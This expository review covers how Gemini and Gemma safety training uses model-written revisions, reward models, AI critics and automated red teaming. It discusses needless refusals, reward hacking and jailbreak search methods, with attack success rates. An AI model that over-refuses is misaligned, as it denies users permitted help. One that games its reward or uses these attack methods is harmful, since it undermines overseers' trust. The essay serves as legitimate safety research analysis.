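*Statutory AI* (2026) reports that four rounds of critique and revision reduced the share of vulnerable answers by at least 42 percentage points, but between 14.5% and 42.8% of answers remained vulnerable, depending on the set-up. A version that used legal norms instead of the constitution did better, leaving 5% to 6.8% of answers vulnerable in one comparison. Some failures therefore come from the revision rules, which Google can rewrite, rather than from the model's limits.

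Filtering the finished answers is another safeguard, but filters can also miss flaws. Zhang and colleagues collected safe answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and used a safety classifier to remove bad ones. Many of the remaining examples contained what they call weak vacillation, in which the reasoning rejected the harmful request but hesitated over its harmless-looking framing, such as an instruction to play a character. Because the answers were safe, the classifier kept them, and the share of examples with this flaw rose from 33% to 66%. In a test on one model, removing the examples with weak vacillation cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. Removing every other risky pattern had made no difference.

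Deleting all the flawed examples would have left only 6.6% of the data, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the instructions for generating it. They told DeepSeek-R1 to refuse rule-breaking requests immediately, without considering other ways to fulfil them. Across four models, the success rate of one strong attack fell from 63% to 13%. Immediate refusal conflicts, however, with Google's aim of looking for a helpful answer within policy before refusing.

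The same conflict appears in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, a multilingual study in which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma-2-2B on OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.0% to 21.6%. The researchers attribute this partly to nuanced answers that stay safe while discussing a sensitive subject, which made up about a third of the data. Removing these answers made the increase smaller, although the narrow fine-tuning probably also made the model lose some of its earlier safety training. Candidate B is an answer of this kind. It is better for the user than Candidate A, but training a small model on such answers may make the model less safe.

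When a model selects between candidate answers, its biases affect the choice. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 model judges pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology. In one example, the answer apologised and then supplied a full list of conspiracy tweets. The judges should have declared a tie, but most favoured the apologetic version, one almost every time. The effect was much smaller when the two answers came from different models. Gemini was not among the judges, but if Google's selector had a similar bias, the example answers it chose would contain more apologies than the policy calls for.

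More speculatively, a model that revises answers could pass on traits that no reader would find in the text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded unfaithful paraphrases and trained another copy on the rest. That copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than one trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was strong for only two of five animals, and they tested only one model as both teacher and student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such transfer to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It is too early to assume that political or safety-related attitudes spread this way through Google's data.

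The best evidence for model revision comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They built a small dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. In the final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution. Training on the full dataset reduced misconduct in the staged dilemmas to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. They chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write the data because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. When they filtered example transcripts instead, a preference model that shared Claude's poor judgement in these situations gave worse results than a specially instructed judge.

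A stronger model is therefore not automatically a better reviser. Pathmanathan and Huang tested seven teacher models and six students, and similarly found that larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not consistently produce safer students. The students also kept some unsafe behaviors from before the training, so even faultless revised answers might not have removed them. An outsider would need to know which model revised Gemini's answers, and how that model behaves on the same requests, to judge how much of this applies to Gemini.

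## Human preference ratings, reward models and AI critics

The next stage of training uses preference data, for which either people or models can judge which answers are better. None of the Gemini or Gemma reports clearly describes safety preference data rated by a model, though a couple of vague phrases in the Gemini reports leave the possibility open. Where the reports say who rated preference data, it was people. Models do related work, such as writing the answers that people compare, choosing between versions of a training set and, by 2025, grading answers during reinforcement learning.

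### Preferences labelled by a model

The second half of Constitutional AI is the clearest published case of a model doing the rating. After Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its revised answers, they had it write two answers to each harmful request. They then gave a separate feedback model the request, both answers and a principle, and asked it in a multiple-choice question which answer was better. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

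In the basic version, the researchers used the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to A and B as the label, such as a 70% probability that A was better. These soft labels gave much better results than rounding each judgement to a win or loss. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, it usually came down clearly in favour of one option, which moved the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Models trained on such labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers restricted the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

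They again chose a principle at random each time and collected one model-generated harmlessness comparison for each of their 182,831 requests. They added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a single preference model on the mixture. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF. With too much training, the final model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most of the hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

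Some of this model's advantage over the one trained entirely on human ratings may come from a change in instructions rather than from its model-generated labels. The human ratings were older and probably rewarded evasive replies, while the workers in the final test had instructions to prefer answers that explained an objection.

### Who rated Gemini 1.0's answers

In its general account of post-training, *Gemini* describes human raters comparing candidate answers or commenting on single ones. Safety was one of the criteria, so people rated at least some answers for safety.

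For harmful requests, the Gemini Team selected queries and model answers, then "collected safety-specific preference data", but the passage does not identify the raters. They were probably people here too, since the passage presents the work as RLHF and the general recipe relies on human raters.

The caption of the report's post-training diagram refers to "human-AI feedback". This could mean that models rated some of the answers, or only that people rated answers written by models. The team could have automated the rating, because it was already using a model to choose between candidate answers for supervised fine-tuning. It also built automated evaluators to imitate human preferences, but the report describes them as tools for guiding development and monitoring online performance, not as a source of training labels.

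### From choices to scores

*Gemma* reports that the team collected pairs of preferences from human raters and trained a reward function on them under the Bradley–Terry model, "similarly to Gemini". *Gemini* doesn't name a formula, so that remark is the best evidence for how Gemini's reward model worked.

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns choices between pairs into scores. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, then

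P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose a user asks for help getting into a partner's phone. Answer A is a refusal that suggests how to raise the underlying worry with the partner, and answer B is a one-line refusal. If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, that a rater prefers A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

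Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. If the reward model gave A a probability of 0.73 and the rater picks A, training widens the score gap in proportion to the remaining 0.27. If the rater picks B, training shifts the scores the other way in proportion to 0.73. Less probable choices therefore change the scores more. Bai and colleagues' narrow range produced milder models because a label of 60% corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.41.

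The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of −3.8 and −4.8 also give 0.73. A comparison between two dangerous answers can therefore teach the reward model which is less bad without teaching it that both are unacceptable. It learns that only if acceptable answers appear in other comparisons, which is one reason the choice of candidate answers matters so much.

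A recorded choice also doesn't include the rater's reason. One rater may prefer an answer because it declines the request, another because it is kind, and a third because it is longer. The reward model has to infer from many such choices which features people valued, and it can easily learn to score longer answers higher when raters partly preferred them for being safe.

### Reward models for Gemma 2, 3 and 4

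The reward model for *Gemma 2* was "an order of magnitude" larger than the policy, the model being trained. If that means ten times larger, the reward model had roughly 90 billion parameters for the 9-billion-parameter policy and 270 billion for the largest policy. The Gemma Team had not released a model that big, so the reward model was presumably based on another Google model.

A small model can thus learn from a scorer with a much better grasp of language. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) offers some support for using a scorer larger than the policy. It reports that, among scorers that gave a verdict without reasoning first, larger ones kept producing better policies even when they were bigger than the policy. Those scorers were language models that generate their verdicts, and Gemma 2's reward model may have worked differently.

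The Gemma Team also oriented the new reward model towards multi-turn conversations. This could help with requests that become harmful gradually, though the team doesn't give safety as its reason. As with the first Gemma, the team used "labelled" preference data entirely in English. It calls the method RLHF but doesn't say who labelled the data.

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the team trained several reward models on human feedback and averaged their weights. Each reward model can pick up accidental preferences, such as giving higher scores for bullet points, and averaging tends to dilute those that the other models don't share. It can't remove a bias found throughout the ratings, because all the reward models learn it.

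Gemma 3 also received rewards for code that ran correctly and for correct answers to mathematics problems. The team lists reducing harmfulness among the aims of reinforcement learning but doesn't say which reward was used for it. It probably came from the reward models trained on human feedback, since running code and checking mathematics answers can't detect hate speech. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's and doesn't discuss reward models or raters.

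### Model judges in Gemma 1

During the development of the first Gemma, the team used a model's preferences, including on safety, to choose training data for supervised fine-tuning. The team collected answers to a set of held-out prompts from a test model and a baseline model, shuffled them, and used a larger, highly capable model to choose between the answers in each pair. Different sets of prompts covered safety, factuality, creativity and instruction following. To bring the larger model's choices closer to human preferences, the team used chain-of-thought prompting, rubrics and constitutions.

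For example, the team might have trained one test model with extra refusals in its data and another without them. If the judge rated the first model's answers to safety prompts higher, that would be a reason to keep the refusals. If the judge also rated that model lower on instruction following, the team would have to decide how much helpfulness to give up. The team says it chose the final mixture to improve helpfulness while minimising harms related to safety and hallucination.

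These judgements may have mattered as much as the reward model's labels, though they were never used as labels themselves. A mistaken verdict on a mixture can add or remove thousands of examples, while a mistaken label affects only one pair of answers. If the judge rated apologetic answers more highly, the team could have made the dataset more apologetic without intending to.

During RLHF, the team used a high-capacity model as an automatic rater to tune the training settings and to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. The team describes the procedure only as a side-by-side comparison with baseline models' answers. A likely warning sign would be a reward that kept climbing while the new answers no longer won the automatic rater's comparisons. Such a check fails if the rater and the reward model share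 a weakness, since both would score the exploit highly. People compared the final release candidates with a rival model, including on prompts about basic safety.

### Human and critic feedback in Gemini 2.5

*Gemini 2.5* calls its method RL\*F, short for Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback. The reward combines signals from the Critic and a Data Reward Model, which learns from human ratings.

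To build the Data Reward Model, the Gemini Team uses "custom data generation recipes" to draw a representative sample of model answers to a set of prompts. People then give feedback on the answers, often by comparing several responses to the same prompt. The Data Reward Model learns to predict these preferences, as Gemini 1.0's reward model did.

The Critic needs no such ratings, only a rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading answers. The team doesn't reproduce its rubrics, but one based on the published policies and aims might ask:

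- Does the answer give instructions that could cause real-world harm?
- Does it refuse although a helpful answer within policy exists?
- If it refuses, does it assume that the user has bad intentions?

The resulting grade becomes part of the reward. If the team decides answers have become too preachy, it can add a criterion and test the new rubric offline, without collecting new ratings.

The Critic provides AI feedback on safety, as in Constitutional AI, but its grades go straight into training, so the method doesn't produce a set of rated pairs that Google could publish. Bai and colleagues' feedback model labelled a dataset of 182,831 comparisons to train a preference model, and someone could check a sample of them. The team using the Critic may keep logs of its grades, but an outsider's best substitute for a dataset would be the rubrics and the name of the model that applied them.

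The Gemini Team doesn't say how much weight each signal gets, and the weights can decide which behaviour wins. Suppose a user asks why people shouldn't mix certain cleaning products. One answer explains the chemistry in full, and human raters tend to like such answers. Another gives a brief warning, which the Critic prefers because the rubric is strict about toxic gases. With invented scores from 0 to 1, the totals would be:

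| Answer | Data Reward Model | Critic | Equal weights | 80% Data Reward Model, 20% Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Brief warning | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

With equal weights, training favours the brief warning, but it favours the full explanation once the Data Reward Model has more than 62.5% of the weight. The real system might not use a weighted average. For example, the Critic could veto dangerous answers or apply only to certain kinds of prompt.

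The team also gave model judgement more influence by increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning and focusing on "model-based generative rewards", in which a model generates the assessment. The Critic is probably an example, although the report doesn't make the connection. More training gives the policy more chances to find answers that a faulty grader scores too highly, and the team runs safety evaluations continuously during training to catch such problems.

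The report also says the team used the model itself to help with quality control in reward modelling. This might have meant flagging or discarding careless ratings, or adding new ones. Of these, only adding ratings would clearly produce AI-rated preference data, and the report doesn't say the team did that.

### Human ratings compared with rubric grades

The main argument for a Critic is that human ratings go out of date. Bai and colleagues' older comparisons, for instance, still favoured evasion after the researchers had decided against it. Google similarly changed its priorities when it found that the Gemini 2.0 models refused too much. Under RL\*F, Google could respond to such a problem by editing the rubric the same day, while the Data Reward Model might need a new round of ratings.

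Rubrics also seem to make models better judges. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models of several sizes scored pairs of answers to health questions. People had already preferred one answer in each pair, and the models agreed with them more often when given a rubric written for the particular question. Rubrics worked better still when their writers could consult a reference answer, so human expertise still mattered. Google's rubrics are "pre-defined", which might mean a single list for a whole policy, and that may help less than one written for each question.

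Judging safety can be harder than judging quality. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, whose judges favoured apologetic answers, also compared those judges' choices with the majority view of three trained annotators. The judges, which could declare a tie, agreed with the majority 62% to 71% of the time. The order of the answers also affected the judges' choices, and for one judge it changed a model's win rate by up to 29 percentage points. Larger judges agreed with people more often but were not consistently harder to mislead. Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions, because only the annotators received a detailed rubric with examples.

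A panel of three judges with opposing biases did better than most single judges, though it still favoured apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, which is roughly what a Critic with a good rubric does. If the Critic grades one answer at a time, the order of the answers can't affect its grades, but an apology could still earn a better grade than the content deserves.

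Some evidence from 2026 is more favourable to AI judges when the questions are narrow. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether each answer was a refusal and whether it gave practically useful harmful content. On a sample of 185 answers, its verdicts on harmful content agreed closely with those of a human annotator, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only one person labelled the sample, so the result doesn't show how far people agree with each other. GPT-4o and Claude gave the same verdict on 95.2% of 250 answers, but their kappa was only 0.67. Most answers were safe, and judges can easily agree on those while still disagreeing about many of the harmful ones.

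*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The study collected 6,642 human labels on four open models' answers to harmful requests; two of the models were Gemma 3 models. Many of the requests were disguised to defeat safety training. Four specialised safety judges performed only slightly better than chance. They were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so adding more judges did not reliably fix the problem.

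The researchers deliberately made these cases difficult by asking people to label only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The judges were also older specialised classifiers rather than current general-purpose models with a rubric. Google's Critic may therefore do far better on ordinary training prompts.

The study's explanation for some of the errors is still relevant to training. One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer a judge rates most harmful. With so many attempts, it often finds a harmless answer that the judge has misread. Reinforcement learning also samples many answers and reinforces the highest-scoring ones, but it would instead push the policy towards harmful answers that the Critic mistakes for safe ones or towards phrases that the Critic overrates. Human ratings don't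 remove this danger, because the policy can also exploit a reward model trained on them.

A Critic's reliability probably also varies by policy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. Google's policy on medical advice may be similarly difficult to apply, since a dangerous recommendation can be polite, fluent and wrong in a single detail. Specialists who can spot that detail would be especially useful raters, but Google doesn't say whether it uses them for preference data.

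The helpful alternatives that Google wants from Gemini are hard to judge too. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used a judge with three versions of its instructions to sort about 2.5 million outputs by behaviour. All three versions produced the same label for 80.2% of outputs that complied and 62.3% of refusals, but for only 48.3% of safe redirections, where a model steers the user towards something harmless. The judge saw the output without the original request, which makes a redirection hard to recognise, and a Critic that sees both should do better. The figures measure only consistency, since people didn't check most of the labels. But if a small change in wording can change how a safe redirection is labelled, the wording of a rubric could affect whether Gemini learns to redirect or to refuse.

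Google could test a Critic against human ratings before using it, but high accuracy on that test would not guarantee that the Critic trains a model well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares scorers that reason before giving a verdict with scorers that answer immediately. The reasoning scorers were more accurate on a fixed test, yet the immediate ones generally trained better policies. The researchers suspect that the reasoning became less reliable as the policy's answers moved away from those the scorer had learned from. They measured the policies with another learned model instead of human raters, so the result depends on that model's judgement.

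Research on rubric rewards for safety is at an early stage. *RUBAS* (2026), which applies them to AI agents, calls that use "underexplored". Combining a Critic with human ratings is a sensible precaution, because a bad answer that one rates highly may get a low rating from the other. How well this works for Gemini depends on how often the Critic and human raters make the same mistakes, and the Gemini 2.5 report gives no figure for their agreement.

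## Automated red teaming as a source of safety data

The Critic grades whatever answers Gemini gives during training, while automated red teaming (ART) searches for prompts that Gemini answers badly. ART supplied some of the queries for Gemini 1.0. *Gemini 2.5* explains how the search works and reports some results.

### Attackers, target and judges

The team describes ART as a game between populations of attackers and a target, the Gemini model under test. The attackers are Gemini models instructed to make the target fail in a defined way, for example by breaking a safety policy or giving an unhelpful answer. They write in ordinary language and have no access to the target's weights, much like a user. Other Gemini models then judge the exchange. Some judges rely on a prompt alone, and others are fine-tuned. The attackers use the judges' scores as a reward to improve their attacks.

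In an invented example, the attackers try to elicit unhelpful answers about a heatwave. One asks how to keep a bedroom cool. The target gives sensible advice, which a judge scores 0.1 for unhelpfulness. Another asks whether insulin is safe in a parked car. The target refuses to discuss medicines, and the judge scores the refusal 0.9. The high score favors similar questions about eye drops, inhalers and thyroid tablets, so the attackers may soon have dozens of harmless questions that the target refuses.

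The team doesn't explain how the attackers learn from the reward. Since they are prompted models, their weights probably stay the same, and the system may show them earlier attempts with the scores. The method affects the data because attackers optimized too heavily for a reward tend to repeat themselves.

### Earlier versions of the method

The same repetition appears in the DeepMind work that the Gemini Team cites as a forerunner. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to write questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller Gopher model, fine-tuned on conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke a chatbot, classified the replies as offensive or inoffensive.

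Without any feedback, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. When the researchers trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, the most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A safety dataset made from those questions would mostly teach the chatbot to handle one kind of question. A less aggressive method put earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring the ones that had worked. This raised the success rate and kept the questions about as varied as before. Google's prompted attackers may work in a similar way.

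*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds variety into the search. The system fills a grid of 100 cells, each combining one of ten risk categories with one of ten styles of request. A model rewrites a prompt from one cell to fit a second cell. A judge then compares the target model's answers to the new prompt and to the one already in the second cell, and the system keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer. It also discards about 24% of rewrites for being too close to their originals. Without this filter, the attack success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 92% to 99%, but a standard measure of similarity between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

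In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write many specific goals for the attacker, each with its own yes-or-no question for grading the target's answer. The attacker still settled on a small set of tactics, so they also rewarded it for differing from its previous attempts. The Gemini Team also cites this work but doesn't say whether Google's attackers get a similar reward or whether a filter removes near-duplicates.

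### Seeds and guidelines

The team steers both attackers and judges with seeds, which include policy guidelines, trending topics and "past escalations", presumably problems that users or staff have already reported. Internal teams help pick topics from the news and identify their risks. News topics can introduce subjects that the policy writers didn't anticipate, such as a new scam or an approaching hurricane.

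Policy experts supply some of the guidelines and help build them into the judges. Gemini drafts others, which people review before use. Each draft has more influence than a single synthetic prompt because it determines what attackers look for and what judges count as a failure. An error in one could lead judges to mislabel thousands of examples.

Perez and colleagues found both benefits and problems in having a model draft such material. To test whether their chatbot discussed some groups of people more offensively than others, they had Gopher generate 10,000 names of groups. The list included gnomes and "people who like brunch", but it also helped them discover that the chatbot was often offensive about white men, which a conventional list of minorities would have missed. They traced this to the chatbot's instructions, and recommended using the method only to suggest possible biases for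 people to check.

Google's reviewers should easily catch a guideline that clearly doesn't belong, but they will find it harder to notice one that is missing. If Gemini drafts 30 rules about medicines and none about storing them, a reviewer who approves or rejects each rule in turn may not see the gap.

### From failed answers to training sets

According to the Gemini Team, automated red teaming (ART) can produce "thousands of informative examples per hour" for each area it covers, including policy violations, tone, helpfulness and neutrality. An informative example might be a prompt that draws an unsafe or biased answer. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released a dataset of 38,961 red-team attacks that people had made on Anthropic's models with their paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. At 2,000 examples an hour, ART would produce that many in under 20 hours.

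The team says that turning failures into evaluation and training sets so quickly has greatly shortened the time between discovering a problem and mitigating it. For an evaluation set, the team needs only the insulin question and a way to grade the answer. For supervised fine-tuning, it needs the question and a good answer, which it might produce with the revision recipe loosely based on Constitutional AI. The original refusal could serve as the worse answer in a preference pair, though the team doesn't mention using ART's failures that way.

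The throughput figure doesn't show how much of this material Gemini learns from. The team doesn't say how many examples enter training, what share of the safety data they make up, or how it filters them. If the attackers find 400 versions of the insulin question, keeping them all could teach the target to answer questions about medicines in cars without reducing its other needless refusals. It is also unclear whether people check the judges' verdicts before an example enters a training set. Google (2025) said in a progress report that its AI raters help with labelling as well as evaluation, so a model may do much of that checking.

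*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a clearer account of the filtering for a later dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a set of harmful requests. Rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, so an automatic rater checked that the model's response was harmful. The researchers had first built a more complicated system, in which an attacker made repeated attempts and learned whether each had succeeded. They dropped it because it was not significantly better than a single rewrite, which suggests that a feedback loop doesn't always justify its added complexity. They call their method adaptive red teaming, which shares the abbreviation ART with the system in the Gemini 2.5 report but is separate from it.

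Google hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of training on ART's output, but Samvelyan and colleagues ran a similar one on Llama 2-chat 7B. They collected 1,500 adversarial prompts in 15 runs, had a larger Llama model write refusals to the prompts from 12 of the runs, and fine-tuned the 7B model on those prompts and refusals. On the 300 prompts from the other three runs, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they repeated the search against the fine-tuned model, the attack success rate reached 39%.

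Both numbers are real improvements, but the gap between them is a reason for caution about evaluation sets made by the same system as the training data. The held-out prompts were new to the model, but they came from a search aimed at weaknesses it had before the training. A new search could look for the weaknesses that remained. Samvelyan and colleagues expected several rounds of searching and training to help further. The Gemini Team refines its data from one model version to the next, which would allow for such rounds.

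### What the violation rates measure

The Gemini Team published ART results for five models. The figures are the percentages of violations that ART found, so lower is better.

| Model | Helpfulness violations | Dangerous-content violations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 24.3% |

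The attackers are rewarded for finding prompts that make the model fail, so their prompts are far harder than normal use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate of a quarter on these prompts therefore doesn't mean that it gives dangerous answers that often in normal use, or even to ordinary questions about dangerous subjects. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, the failure rate for the same chatbot and classifier ranged from 3.7% to more than 40%, depending on how the attacker chose its questions.

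The rates are more useful for comparing models, if the comparison was fair. From 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro, dangerous-content violations fell by 44% and helpfulness violations by 31%. Most of the improvement on dangerous content came with the 2.0 generation, and 2.5 Flash did slightly worse than 2.0 Flash. Helpfulness violations fell more steadily, and the team used them as its example of ART's impact.

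Judging whether the comparison was fair requires knowing whether the attackers searched for new prompts against each model or reused old ones. Samvelyan and colleagues found that prompts developed against Mistral 7B succeeded 96% of the time on that model but only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B. If Google had developed its prompts mainly against the 1.5 models, the later ones would look safer than they were. Changing the attackers or judges between models could also raise or lower the rates. Google gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so the small difference between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash is hard to interpret. It also gives no ART rates for the other five safety policies.

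As the target model improves, automated attackers need more attempts to collect the same amount of training data. If the published rates count every attempt, the attackers need about 4,100 attempts to find 1,000 dangerous-content failures in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 16,400 to find 1,000 helpfulness failures. The failures that take longest to find may also be the most valuable, since earlier training didn't fix them.

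### When every player is Gemini

The attackers, judges and target all come from the same family of models, so they may make the same mistakes. For example, the target might answer the insulin question by saying that a few hours in a hot car will not damage the insulin, which is dangerous advice because heat can spoil it. A judge that makes the same mistake would give the answer a low score for policy violations. The attackers would then get no reward for the question and would move on to other subjects. The loop can therefore steer the search away from mistakes that the judge and the target share.

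Perez and colleagues recognised that a language model's biases limit both the attacker and the classifier. They also saw an advantage in using the target model as its own attacker, because the problems it can find should overlap heavily with the problems it has. In one case, the attacker generated a question requesting a specific organisation's email address, which the target had memorised from its training data, whereas an attacker from another model family might never have generated that question.

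Experiments with Llama also show that related models can expose many failures. Samvelyan and colleagues used a Llama 2 model both to write prompts and to judge the answers of a smaller Llama 2 model. GPT-4, from a different company, confirmed the prompts' 92% success rate. On 100 examples, GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the failures were real, but it can't show how many others the Llama judge missed, because GPT-4 judged only answers to prompts that the search had kept.

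A judge can also label a harmless response as harmful. In a cybersecurity version of the experiment, automatic judges from the Llama family counted every prompt in the final grids as a successful attack on four Llama models. Human experts put the success rate at 94% and 92% for two of the models and 80% for the other two. If such false positives entered a safety training set, a reviser might replace a good answer with a refusal.

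Google's human-written policies partly address the problem. A rule against advice that contradicts medical consensus at least directs the judge to check whether the insulin answer is medically sound, but it doesn't supply the missing fact about heat. The fine-tuned judges might catch more of these errors if they were trained on specialists' labels, but the Gemini Team doesn't say what data it used to train them. When looking for unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues averaged the score from their model-written grading question with the score from a separate moderation system. A second judge helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, so a model from another developer would be a natural choice for Google.

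Human red teamers are a better defence, since they can pursue subjects that Gemini wouldn't raise. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes specialists outside the development team who deliberately look for weaknesses, with ART as a complement. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's Content Adversarial Red Team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and AI agents. Perez and colleagues' results support having both, because people and models were evidently trying different things. Of the questions that paid people had written to provoke a chatbot, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the untrained attacker model and at most 19% of those from the trained versions. It would be useful to know how many of the failures that Google's human teams found had escaped ART, but neither Google document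 includes that figure.

Outside testers are more independent still. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, external groups had several weeks of access, could turn off safety filters, and designed their own tests. However, they tested an early version rather than the final one, and no external group had tested the Flash models for safety when Google published the report. The groups concentrated on areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous systems, so they could easily have missed a mistake about insulin as well. One group tested how the model might help people who wanted to undermine democracy or radicalise others, which Google's internal evaluations had not covered. Google passed the findings to the relevant teams for monitoring and, where necessary, mitigation.

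## Synthetic answers and filtering in the open Gemma models

Google's open Gemma models learn many of their answers from larger models. Researchers call this process distillation, the larger model the teacher, and the smaller one the student. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that "distillation" has two meanings. In the original technical sense, the student learns to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In the looser sense, the student trains on text the teacher has written. The Gemma Team has done both, but only the second produces a dataset of answers that someone could read or filter.

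### Four generations of answers

*Gemma* reports that the Gemma Team fine-tuned the first generation on "synthetic and human-generated prompt-response pairs", all in English. It doesn't give the proportions or name the model that wrote the synthetic pairs, so a refusal in this dataset could have come from a contractor or a model.

*Gemma 2* states more clearly than the other three reports that a model wrote most of the answers. The team used synthetic and real prompts, with answers "predominantly synthetically generated by the teacher", which the report describes only as a larger model. This description covers the whole dataset, so people may still have written most of the answers to harmful requests. The largest Gemma 2 model has 27 billion parameters, so its teacher must have been larger than any Gemma model Google had released, and was presumably a Gemini model.

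Some of the real prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. The team took the prompts "but not the answers" and doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that the answers came from many chatbots, each with its own standard for what to refuse. If the teacher answers all the prompts again, the student learns a single standard. Real prompts may also include harmful requests that generated prompts miss, but the team doesn't say whether it kept the harmful prompts in the collection. It used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a harmful topic missing from one would have been missing from both.

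For Gemma 3, the team distilled from "a large IT teacher" (IT means instruction-tuned). This teacher had already been post-trained, so it had presumably learned to refuse harmful requests. The team then used reinforcement learning, with rewards meant to improve helpfulness and several skills "while minimizing model harmfulness". The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* no longer describes where the prompts came from or what share of the answers a model wrote.

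The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* is even briefer. It describes its post-training approach as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The report doesn't say whether the training data included reasoning about harmful requests or, if it did, who or what wrote it.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Gemma 2* contains a formula for distillation. Training adjusts the student's probabilities, P_S, to make this loss as small as possible:

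−Σ P_T(x | x_c) log P_S(x | x_c)

Here x_c is the text so far, x is a possible next token, and P_T is the teacher's probability for that token. The sum covers all such tokens. The report gives the formula when describing pre-training, where the text consists of web pages, code and science articles. The team pre-trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models this way and the largest one without a teacher. The report gives no formula for post-training, but the same calculation would work on an answer to a harmful request.

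Suppose that only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Using natural logarithms, the loss is

−(0.9 × ln 0.6 + 0.1 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.55

If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would be

−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

That is the minimum, so training moves the student towards refusing 90% of the time and no further. The minimum isn't zero because the teacher doesn't assign all its probability to one answer.

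Training on teacher-written answers gives the same result on average, but with more variation. With the formula, the push on the refusal token's score equals the gap between the two models' probabilities, which is 0.3. With a written answer, the student trains only on the token the teacher produced. Nine times in ten that token is a refusal, which pushes the student towards refusing with a strength of 0.4. One time in ten the teacher complies, which pushes the student away from refusing with a strength of 0.6. The average is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3. But a dataset with only one answer per prompt can't average out the variation for that prompt, so the student trains on either a refusal or compliance, with no information about how likely the teacher was to give the other.

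The Gemma Team found that distillation made small models much more capable. A model with 2 billion parameters that learned from a teacher averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 without one. The team doesn't report a similar comparison for safety.

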